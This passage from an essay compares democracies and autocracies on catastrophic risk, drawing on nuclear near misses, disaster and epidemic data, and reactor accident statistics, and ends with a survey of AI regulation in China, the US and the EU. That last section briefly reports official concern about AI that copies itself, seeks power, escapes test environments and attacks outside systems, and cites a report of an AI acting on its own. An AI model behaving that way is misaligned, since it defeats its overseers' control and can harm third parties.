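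The later instructions were cruder than their purpose required. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, they called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or accidental (Burr 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). Johnson's advisers unanimously told him to change this in October 1968, and he did so the next day. Documents on these arrangements first became public about thirty years later.

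Advance authority had a legitimate purpose, which was to keep an enemy from stopping retaliation by killing the president. If that were possible, the enemy would have a reason to strike first, and the president would have a reason to fire at the first sign of an attack. Kennedy also reduced the danger from lower ranks. According to OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, he ordered locks in June 1962 for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, partly to guard against an "individual psychotic".

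Soviet leaders trusted their officers less. Special units separate from the combat forces guarded the warheads, and by the 1980s only the top leadership could order a launch. On most accounts, this meant the party leader acting with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. A ruler who fears a coup has good reason to keep nuclear weapons away from his generals. This suspicion, which also leaves autocrats badly informed, may therefore have made unauthorised use less likely.

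The Soviet Union also prepared for the death of its leader, with a system called Perimeter that went into service in 1985. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the General Staff was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Like the American instructions, Perimeter gave a leader less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could not deter a first strike.

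China was the most cautious of the three for a long time. When it tested its first bomb in 1964, under Mao Zedong, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It built only a few hundred, while the superpowers built tens of thousands. It also apparently stored most of its warheads away from their missiles. An unchecked ruler thus chose a much safer posture than either superpower did, though poverty and technical weakness also limited what he could build.

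This posture has been changing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025, compared with about 260 ten years earlier. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and would have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also thinks China is preparing to fire as soon as it detects an attack, without waiting for the first explosion. China repeated its no-first-use pledge in November 2025. Xi Jinping has removed two successive heads of the missile force, and in January 2026 the government announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general. These moves may tighten Xi's control of the weapons, but they could also leave fewer officers willing to tell him that an alarm is false.

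### The Petrov alarm

Such a false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He doubted that an American attack would begin with only five missiles, and radar had not confirmed any. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

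Petrov could not launch missiles himself, so the common claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is too strong. But US-Soviet relations were very bad, Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and a confident report from him would have given them only minutes to decide. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up his logbook, and the incident stayed secret until the 1990s.

American warning systems failed too. In November 1979 screens at the North American air defence command showed a training exercise as a real Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. The clearest difference, as with the reactors, was in disclosure. Newspapers reported these failures within days or weeks, and two senators published an investigation in 1980.

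### The Cuban missile crisis

Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1962 to put nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which the United States had already tried to overthrow, and to offset the American lead in long-range missiles cheaply. He took the plan to the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member, warned that the Americans would not accept the missiles, but the others went along. The members held the deployment against Khrushchev when he fell in 1964, but they had done little to restrain him.

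An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, the ExComm, and kept the discovery from the public for six days while they argued. Most of them at first favoured bombing the sites, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff kept pressing for a large air strike and an invasion. The group gradually moved towards a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to withdraw. In December, Kennedy said they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had acted in the first 24 hours.

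The debate improved Kennedy's decision, but it was a weak democratic check. He chose the participants, and congressional leaders learned of the missiles only hours before he announced the blockade on 22 October. On 27 October he was more willing than most of his advisers to trade American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. He made that offer secretly, and in 1989 his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, admitted cutting it from Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis.

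Neither leader fully controlled his own forces. Sagan describes several of the American incidents below, and most of the Soviet ones became known after the Cold War.

| Date in October | Country | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | United States | General Thomas Power broadcast the Strategic Air Command's heightened alert uncoded |
| 25 | United States | A guard in Minnesota mistook a bear for a saboteur, and a miswired alarm sent nuclear-armed fighters in Wisconsin towards take-off |
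| 26 | United States | The Air Force test-fired a long-range missile from California |
| 27 | United States | A spy plane strayed over Siberia, and fighters with nuclear missiles took off to protect it |
| 27 | Soviet Union | Generals in Cuba had an American plane shot down without Moscow's permission |
| 27 | Soviet Union | A submarine captain, harassed by American destroyers, reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo |

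According to one crew member, the submarine's captain calmed down partly because Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, objected. Others who served on the Soviet submarines have questioned parts of this story. The evidence is stronger that Soviet troops in Cuba had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons, which the US government did not know about until 1992. Moscow seems to have told their commander during the summer that he could use some of these weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact. Moscow ruled this out during the crisis, but the order could not physically prevent their use. Tight Soviet control of nuclear weapons therefore failed, or nearly failed, when Khrushchev sent some of them 6,000 miles away.

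The American instructions on advance use were in force throughout. In January 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said he feared that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. According to the National Security Archive, he still recommended that Johnson renew the instructions in 1964.

Khrushchev's risky decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba began the crisis, although American missiles in Turkey and American attempts to overthrow Castro helped provoke it. Concentrated authority then probably helped to end it. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both more cautious than many of their subordinates, and Khrushchev was able to order the missiles home within a week of Kennedy's speech without consulting Castro.

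### Which autocracies pursue the bomb

Rivalry may explain why both superpowers armed, but most of their allies and enemies never sought nuclear weapons. Several statistical studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek them. The political scientists Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that these studies missed an effect by treating all autocracies alike. They expected personalist rulers to want the bomb more, because it deters foreign intervention without strengthening generals who might stage a coup. Such rulers also face fewer people who could refuse to fund it.

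*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), an earlier draft of the article, gives detailed results for 1946 to 2009. Way and Weeks identified personalist regimes up to 1999 using eight factual questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. They classify Stalin and Mao as personalist, but not Khrushchev. They took the dates of nuclear programmes from two datasets because historians disagree about when some programmes began.

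| Measure | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Years spent pursuing the bomb, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| Years spent pursuing the bomb, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes relative to others, after adjustment | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |

The adjusted figures account for a country's number of land borders, military and industrial resources, and income. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so multiplying them by 4.95 would raise a 2.1% chance to about 9.6%. Way and Weeks left alliances and past conflicts out of their main models because a personalist ruler may have caused them. The result held when they added measures of conflict and rivalry as a test.

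A regime can also spend many years pursuing the bomb because it is bad at building one. Libya tried from 1970 to 2003 and failed. Way and Weeks therefore ran a separate analysis of when programmes started. In one of its models, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as others to start a programme in a given year. Starting a programme is the better measure of a ruler's choice, but the analysis depends on only 15 to 17 programmes, and in some versions the result was not significant at the 5% level.

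The data also leave out the American programme, the most important one, because countries drop out once they have the bomb and the United States had it before 1946. Britain, France, Israel and India were also democracies when they built theirs. So personalist regimes have been more likely to try to build nuclear weapons, but democracies make up about half of the ten or so states that succeeded.

In an interview with On Wisconsin, Weeks connects this with her research on war. She divides autocracies into four types. In "machines", which are civilian regimes, and "juntas", which are military ones, elites can remove the leader. Nobody can restrain "bosses", who are civilian rulers, or "strongmen", who are military ones. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, she found that machines started conflicts no more often than democracies did, and that the other three types started more. A junta's elites can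 punish the leader, but they are soldiers, who tend to be readier to use force. The pattern for nuclear weapons is slightly different, with bosses and strongmen pursuing them more than the other types do.

Personalist rulers may also have drawn a lesson from recent history. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators, evidently Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, lost power and their lives after ending their nuclear programmes.

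### Why many of their projects fail

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), argues that rulers who govern through personal favours often run weapons projects badly. All seven dedicated projects that he counts as starting before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about 17 years. Many of the later projects were in states with such rulers, who interfered with their scientists, set impossible deadlines and promoted loyal people over competent ones, so the best scientists lost interest or left. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, also studied how the Iraqi and Libyan regimes handled their nuclear projects.

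Stalin is the obvious exception. He got a bomb four years after Hiroshima, helped by spies inside the American project. Way and Weeks explain that his regime was personalist but had a highly developed bureaucracy, whereas Hymans's argument is about regimes with weak institutions. Bad management lowers the risk to the world as long as it keeps a dictator from getting a bomb. If he gets one anyway, it could make his arsenal more prone to accidents, though there is little direct evidence of this.

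### Whether the type of autocracy predicts the risk

The type of autocracy is a better guide to whether a state will seek nuclear weapons than whether it is an autocracy at all. Earlier studies that simply compared democracies with autocracies found almost no difference. Way and Weeks found that their result for personalist autocracies hardly changed when they added a separate category for all other autocracies.

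The typology has been much less useful for explaining what happens after a state has the weapons. The Soviet Union was a party-based regime when it put missiles in Cuba, and its opponent was a democracy. Mao, whom almost nobody could restrain, kept a small arsenal and left it off alert. But the evidence on how personalist rulers behave with nuclear weapons is limited. They have had them for roughly 35 years in total: less than four under Stalin, twelve under Mao and about twenty under the Kim family since North Korea's first test. The United States alone has had them for 81 years.

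Personalist regimes may be becoming more common. Their share of autocracies rose from 23% in 1988 to 40% in 2010, according to CNAS (2021). Many scholars would now include Vladimir Putin's Russia, and Putin has repeatedly hinted at nuclear use since he invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law under which its forces must launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. The American instructions of the 1960s had a similar purpose, but Johnson had advisers who could tell him they were dangerous.

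## What cross-national statistics can and cannot show

A historian who studies catastrophic risk has to pick cases, and a different choice might give a different answer. Statistics covering every country avoid that problem, but most of the available figures are about economic growth, floods and disease, and very few are about dangerous technology.

### Why the spread matters more than the average

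Suppose that democracies and autocracies both grow by 2% a year on average, but growth varies more among autocracies, with a standard deviation of 3 points compared with 2 among democracies. If growth follows a bell curve, about 0.13% of democracies will shrink by more than 4% a year, compared with 2.3% of autocracies. Autocracies are then 17 times as likely to suffer a slump of that size, despite having the same average growth, and the ratio rises for worse slumps, reaching about 400 for those of more than 7%.

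Wide variation in economic growth has compensations, because some countries get economic miracles. But if one autocracy lets a pandemic virus escape, excellent laboratories in ten others do nothing to offset the harm. Because such a catastrophe crosses borders, the world's risk depends heavily on its worst-run states.

### The autocratic gamble

Growth varies more widely across autocracies than across democracies, a pattern economists call the autocratic gamble. Knutsen compared average growth per person over whole decades, starting in 1790.

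| Annual growth over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 10th percentile | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| 5th percentile | −2.7% | −0.5% |

An economy that shrinks by 2.7% a year loses about a quarter of its size in ten years. Knutsen also estimated that autocracy raises the chance of a shrinking economy five years later by about 5 percentage points, from a baseline of 34%.

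The finding that economic growth varies more under autocracy is fairly robust. It holds in statistical tests that are less sensitive to extreme values and when researchers leave out richer countries, and it is clearest for closed autocracies. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, in *Electing for stability*, also find that democracy makes a country's output less volatile from year to year. The evidence is weaker when Knutsen compares each country only with itself at other times. A finer measure of democracy still predicts steadier growth in those comparisons, but a simple split between democracies and autocracies no longer does so reliably.

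Knutsen's results on types of autocracy partly match the nuclear evidence. Single-party regimes grew about one percentage point a year faster than personalist ones, and autocracies with well-organised parties did better than those without. But growth was no faster, and if anything slower, where legislatures constrained the autocrat more. This fits poorly with the view that veto points improve decisions, although a legislature that slows growth might still stop a dangerous project.

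### Whether good and bad rulers explain the gamble

The obvious explanation for the gamble is that an autocrat's ability matters more because fewer people can overrule him. In 2005, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found some support for this by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after the deaths of democratic leaders.

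In *Benevolent Autocrats*, a preliminary draft, Easterly (2011) argues that this effect is too small and short-lived to explain why growth varies more under autocracy. He found that growth varied far more within each ruler's term than from one ruler to the next, especially in autocracies. If rulers caused most of the variation, the opposite should be true. Lasting differences between countries explained little of the variation either. He thinks the best of the usual explanations is that democracies are better at absorbing shocks such as a collapse in commodity prices. But autocracies also tend to be poorer and more prone to war, and once he controlled for such differences, autocracy no longer reliably predicted volatile growth.

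Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much individual leaders contributed to growth. Of 650 leaders with at least three years in office, they could distinguish the contribution of only about 45 from zero. The quality of leadership seemed to vary more in autocracies, but growth there is so erratic that autocrats were no more likely to be among the 45. A leader's average growth rate was a worse guide to the leader's contribution than assuming that all leaders are equally good.

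If decades of annual growth figures rarely show whether a ruler is good for an economy, a few years without a catastrophe show even less about whether a ruler is careful with dangerous technology, because catastrophes are much rarer than recessions. This weakens the case for trusting a ruler with power on the basis of a good record.

### Do autocrats govern for the long term?

People sometimes defend autocracy by arguing that a ruler who need not win elections can plan further ahead. Such a ruler might invest in safety that pays off only after decades. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) tests the general claim with data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019.

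They could not observe rulers' motives, so they built a proxy for what they call long-term benevolence from six V-Dem ratings. Three cover whether leaders, when justifying important policies, give public reasons, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. The other three cover whether spending goes on public goods or on favoured groups, and how equally people can get good basic schooling and healthcare. They combined the ratings into a single score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation in a set of measures. The score captures about 67% of that variation and gives the six ratings roughly equal weight.

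Millemaci and colleagues then averaged each country's scores by decade. They counted a country as a stable democracy only if it was democratic throughout the decade, and compared these countries with all the others. The table gives the democratic advantage in standard deviations of the score. The full set of controls covers religion, legal tradition, geography and population density. The last column uses LASSO, a technique that selects which controls to include.

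| Decade | No controls | Full controls | Controls chosen by LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.70 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| 1970s | 1.78 | 1.40 | 1.57 |
| 1980s | 1.73 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| 1990s | 1.47 | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| 2000s | 1.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 2010s | 1.28 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The gap is large with full controls, exceeding 0.85 in every decade. It falls below 0.85 in the 1990s and 2000s with LASSO, so the size of the advantage depends somewhat on the method.

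Millemaci and colleagues also found no autocratic gamble in benevolence. A larger share of democracies than of autocracies scores above any given threshold. In the 2010s Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty highest scorers, and Paraguay was the only democracy among the twenty lowest. Some autocracies grow very fast, but hardly any stand out for governing in their citizens' long-term interests. They conclude that fast growth under autocracy probably comes from rulers' self-interest.

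One objection is that the gap exists partly by definition, because giving public reasons and respecting counterarguments are almost parts of democracy. Millemaci and colleagues repeated the analysis with only public goods, health and education, and most of the results held. However, the narrower score no longer predicted later public investment, and the original score's ability to predict it had been their main evidence that the score measured something real. V-Dem also supplies both the regime labels and the ratings, so an expert who dislikes a government may mark it down on both.

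### The limits of the instruments

Causation is harder to establish, because countries that already cared about public welfare may have been more likely to become democracies. Millemaci and colleagues address this with instruments, factors that affect whether a country is democratic but should affect benevolence only through that. One is the share of farmland suited to irrigation, since countries with such land tend to be more autocratic today. The other is how long a population's ancestors lived under the medieval Eastern and Western Churches. On one theory, the Western Church's marriage rules broke up powerful kin groups, which helped representative institutions develop.

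These estimates also favour democracy, and in most decades by more than the ordinary estimates do. But the instruments may fail the second condition, since churches also ran schools and hospitals and may have shaped attitudes to public welfare directly. The instruments are also weak in the 1980s, 2000s and 2010s, when their strength statistic falls below the common rule-of-thumb threshold of 10. Millemaci and colleagues say only that the results shift the burden of proof to defenders of autocracy, which seems about right.

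Even a perfect version of this study would not show how a country's political system affects technological risk, because the score includes schools and clinics but not reactors, laboratories or weapons. The Soviet Union, for example, funded good schools while secretly making anthrax.

### Deaths and damage from natural disasters

Research on disasters is more relevant, because it measures how well governments protect people from sudden danger. Several studies have found that disasters kill fewer people in democracies. *Gimme Shelter* (Ahlbom and Povitkina, 2016) argues that this advantage depends on whether the state can carry out its policies, since a corrupt ministry may never build the flood shelters that voters demand.

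Ahlbom and Povitkina studied the average number of people affected by each natural disaster in 125 countries. They counted people who needed urgent help, not people who died. They rated each country from 0 to 10 on democracy, including how equally citizens share power, and on quality of government, which covers corruption, law and order and the bureaucracy. Without controls, each extra point of democracy was associated with about 36% fewer people affected. (Their paper gives 56.5%, but their coefficient of −0.448 implies a fall of 1 − e^−0.448 ≈ 0.36.) When they controlled for quality of government, income, population and disaster frequency, the figure fell to about 13% and was only marginally significant.

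Their main result comes from letting the effect of democracy vary with the quality of government:

effect of one more point of democracy = 0.471 − 0.106 × quality of government

The outcome is the logarithm of the number of people affected, so a positive effect means more people affected. At a quality score of 8, each additional point on the democracy scale is associated with about 31% fewer people affected. At a score of 3, roughly that of Bangladesh, it is associated with about 17% more. The harmful effect in badly run states may be real, but more democratic states may also record more victims because a free press and active charities count them more thoroughly.

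The pattern holds only between countries. When a country became more democratic, Ahlbom and Povitkina found no significant change in the number of people affected. This may be because dykes and warning systems last for decades, but the pattern could also come from other lasting differences between countries. Their data also lack Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain, well-run autocracies that might have changed the result.

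PRIO's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* describes a model of flood deaths from 2015 to 2018. The researchers compare the number of deaths expected under actual political conditions with the number expected if every country were governed like New Zealand. New Zealand is democratic, but also peaceful and well administered, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of elections.

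### SARS and Covid-19

Epidemics are a harder test than floods of whether governments disclose disasters, because the first government to notice a new disease can conceal it for a while. One cross-national estimate is that democracy cuts deaths from epidemics by about 70%, other things being equal, mainly through fair elections and checks on the executive.

SARS killed 774 people worldwide. Doctors in the Chinese province of Guangdong saw the first cases in November 2002, but the government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. On 3 April the health minister said Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew of many more and wrote to two television stations, which did not broadcast his letter. *Time* magazine published his account a few days later. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's total from 37 cases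 to 339 and dismissed the minister and the city's mayor. It then contained the disease within about three months, which fits Caplan's view that such regimes can handle dangers they take seriously.

The concealment of Covid-19 was shorter but did far more harm. On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat, and police reprimanded him four days later. Chinese state laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January, when a Shanghai team released it without permission. The authorities closed that team's laboratory the next day. According to documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials on 14 January that the situation was severe. The public learned six days later that the virus spread between people.

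Elected leaders also misled people about Covid-19. On 7 February 2020 President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu, and later said he had wanted to play it down. The public heard recordings of these conversations in September. New York's state government left thousands of nursing-home residents who died in hospital out of its published count of nursing-home deaths. The state's elected attorney general exposed this in January 2021. But American doctors could describe what they were seeing without being questioned by the police, and other officials and newspapers published figures that the president disliked.

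The Covid-19 death toll by regime type depends heavily on whose numbers one uses. The WHO estimates excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond what earlier years would predict. These estimates include deaths that governments missed or hid. The following figures cover 2020 and 2021.

| | Reported Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people | Estimated excess deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 215 | about 740 |
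| United States | about 250 | about 280 |

Russia did slightly better than the United States by its official count but more than twice as badly by the WHO's estimate. But one pair of countries cannot establish a rule. Among democracies, Peru and Bulgaria had some of the world's highest excess death rates, and Taiwan and New Zealand had some of the lowest. In a footnote, Millemaci and colleagues cite one analysis in which democracies with high trust in government did best and another in which regime type was not central. They add that the samples are too small for reliable conclusions.

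Whether China's COVID-19 policy looks like a success depends on the period measured. Strict controls kept deaths very low for almost three years. In December 2022 the government abruptly abandoned them, when many old people were under-vaccinated. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the following five weeks, while a study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated about 1.9 million excess deaths in two months.

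### Which figures concern technology

Almost none of this evidence is about technological hazards. Growth is not one, and neither are floods and earthquakes, although dams and building codes affect how many people they kill. SARS came from animals. Covid-19 probably did too, but a laboratory accident remains possible, and the Chinese government has not given the WHO all the information it requested. If the virus did escape from a laboratory, Covid-19 would be the deadliest technological accident in history, and it would have happened in an autocracy. Nobody can yet say whether a comparison of technological accidents should include it.

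Industrial accidents are the most relevant category, but researchers usually sort them by region or wealth. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation*, which examines 105 major industrial disasters, finds that workers in industrialising countries face far greater hazards than those in developed ones. In a separate count of 1,054 industrial disasters from 1995 to 2021, 68% were in Asia. Asia includes Japan, India and China, so this figure cannot be used to compare regimes.

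A comparison of deaths by regime would depend on a few huge events. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people in democratic India. In 1975, the Banqiao dam and dozens of smaller ones failed in China during a typhoon. Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to more than 200,000. The Chinese government kept the toll secret for decades, so a researcher working in 1980 would have missed the worst industrial disaster of the period.

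### What can mislead the comparison

Income is the most familiar problem. Rich countries are more often democratic and can also afford better hospitals, inspectors and reactors. In Ahlbom and Povitkina's study, most of democracy's apparent benefit disappeared once the controls included income and the quality of government. But if democracy makes countries richer, which recent evidence on growth tends to support, then some of the safety that money buys is a benefit of democracy, and controlling for income hides it. Millemaci and colleagues leave income out of their controls for this reason.

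Reporting bias is harder to correct. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which governments cannot easily fake. He estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%. This could inflate the spread of their growth rates as well as the average. In the data that Millemaci and colleagues use, growth has a standard deviation of 3.44 points across autocracies and 1.83 across democracies. If every autocracy inflated its growth by the same 35%, the true spread would be 3.44 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 2.55, which is still clearly wider than for democracies. If some autocracies instead hid their slumps, the worst outcomes would look milder and the reported figures would understate the spread.

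For accidents the bias probably favours autocracies, since more of their failures are missing from the count.

Powerful democracies may also treat other democracies better. If Western governments protect and lend to democracies and impose sanctions on autocracies, democracies will do better even if their institutions achieve nothing. Some evidence suggests that democracy's apparent benefits shrink when studies control for sanctions and for military relations with the West. In Haiti, for example, Easterly and Pennings rank General Raoul Cédras as having the most clearly negative effect on growth, but he had overthrown an elected president, and foreign sanctions then severely damaged the economy. It is debatable whether to blame the damage on the sanctions or on the coup that provoked them. The same problem affects technology. In the 1990s Western governments paid for safety improvements at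 Soviet-designed reactors in Bulgaria and Lithuania, so those countries' later safety records do not reflect only their own new institutions.

Better data cannot fix the last problem. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so no history that people can study contains such an event, however dangerous the past was. A world with a 1% annual risk of extinction would survive 80 years about 45% of the time (0.99^80), compared with 92% at an annual risk of 0.1%. Ordinarily, survival would favor the lower risk by about two to one. But survivors would observe their survival either way, and philosophers disagree about whether they may treat it as evidence at all.

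Near misses help a little, because people can survive a false alarm and write about it. But survivorship bias affects this evidence too, since any alarm that led to nuclear war would have left few people to study it. The bias does not obviously favour either type of regime, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would remove the records of democracies and autocracies alike.

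### Reactor accidents per year of operation

Nuclear power offers the best chance of a direct test, because both autocracies and democracies have run similar reactors for decades and operating time is easy to measure. The IAEA's reactor database covers roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one power reactor operating for a year). Classifying countries by their regime at the time puts about 3,000 of these in autocracies, mostly in the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and 17,000 in democracies. This split is a rough estimate, since countries such as Ukraine and India have changed category or are borderline cases.

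Three power-station accidents have badly damaged a reactor core and become known worldwide as disasters: Three Mile Island and Fukushima in democracies, and Chernobyl in an autocracy. This count excludes Kyshtym and Windscale because they were military plants outside the database.

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The exact 95% interval for the rate excludes rates so low that there would be less than a 2.5% chance of seeing as many accidents as actually happened, or more, and rates so high that there would be less than a 2.5% chance of seeing as few, or fewer. For one observed accident, the interval for the expected number is 0.025 to 5.57, and for two, it is 0.24 to 7.22. Dividing these limits by the number of reactor-years gives the interval for the rate.

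| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years | about 3,000 | about 17,000 |
| Severe accidents | 1 | 2 |
| Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Exact 95% interval | 0.08 to 18.6 | 0.14 to 4.2 |

The autocratic rate is 2.8 times the democratic one, but the intervals overlap almost completely. If both systems were equally safe, each accident would have a 15% chance of happening in an autocracy, because autocracies have 15% of the reactor-years. The chance of at least one of three accidents happening there would be 1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%, so Chernobyl would not be surprising even if regime type made no difference. An exact interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.05 to 54, so autocratic reactors could be anywhere from twenty times safer than democratic ones to fifty times more dangerous.

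Small changes in how accidents are counted make a large difference. Counting Fukushima's three meltdowns separately raises the democratic total to four and cuts the ratio of autocratic to democratic accident rates from 2.8 to 1.4, though this is probably a mistake because the meltdowns had a single cause. The Soviet government kept the 1975 accident at Leningrad quiet. If that accident had been severe, autocracies would have two severe accidents, and the probability of at least that many would be 11% if the underlying rates were equal. Autocracies would have needed four for a conventional two-sided test to find a significant difference between the rates.

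Even then, the test could not identify the cause of a higher rate in autocracies. Only the Soviet Union built reactors of Chernobyl's type, so the difference might reflect one bad design rather than autocracy in general.

More operating experience would help very slowly. If accidents continued at exactly the observed rates, an exact test would distinguish the two rates only after about eight accidents in autocracies and sixteen in democracies. Reaching those totals would take eight times the world's operating experience to date, or more than three further centuries with about 420 reactors running.

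## How AI developers and governments have behaved under different regimes

The four stages apply to AI because governments and companies have already taken risks with it, received warnings, disclosed accidents or failed to disclose them, and changed course. No AI accident has yet killed people on the scale of a famine or a reactor explosion, so there are no death tolls to compare. Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable systems.

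### What the rules require

China has more binding national law on AI than the United States does. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes three sets of rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, covering recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media such as deepfakes (2023) and generative AI (2023). Developers must register public products and pass a security assessment before launch, and their models must reflect "core socialist values". Some provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", are too vague to enforce.

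China's first draft of its generative AI rules, in April 2023, required developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which nobody could do. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the regulator softened the text within three months. This shows that experts can change Chinese policy, but these critics were asking for fewer restrictions when the government wanted growth. ChatGPT had just shown that China was behind in AI, and the Chinese economy was weak. Singer and Sheehan argue that the leadership loosens control when it feels technologically vulnerable and tightens it when it feels strong. A scientist asking the government to slow down might have much less success.

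Chinese guidance on catastrophic risk is newer and mostly non-binding. A national standards committee published an AI safety framework in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework already included a scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". A third edition, with an updated list of risks, came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

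In May 2026 three Chinese government departments issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A recent amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI safety, but *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, notes that the amendment gives developers no new binding duties.

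The United States has no comparable federal statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

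The European Commission gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

| Rule | Deadline for a report | What it covers | Who receives the report |
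|---|---|---|---|
| China, since November 2025 | 1 to 4 hours | Cybersecurity incidents on any network | Government departments |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Critical safety incidents" | State emergency office |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Safety incidents | State government |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | European Commission |

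China's deadlines are the shortest. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties* notes that companies and managers face heavier penalties if they conceal an incident and serious harm follows. But none of these rules sets a deadline for telling the public. A Chinese official who learns of an accident within an hour can keep it secret for years, and no newspaper or court can make him publish it. California's rule also counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so it might not cover an AI agent that broke into another company's computers.

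### Two readings of Chinese policy

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at the think tank CNAS argued that AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), which CNAS published in June, argues that Chinese AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" and exists to keep the Communist Party in control. Remler points out that the rules give officials access to training data and that the 2025 safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. He also says that Chinese companies cannot refuse a party request, either legally or politically.

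Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment see real concern about catastrophe in China's 2025 AI framework, which they describe as the work of many of the country's leading AI experts, with contributions from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. They find growing worry in it about the misuse of open models and about loss of control.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces this worry to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Members of that group helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. Singer and colleagues think these experts are sincere but suspect the government backed the association mainly to gain a voice in international discussions.

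Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. The concern is harder to dismiss as diplomatic posturing because a domestic regulator raised it in such specific terms.

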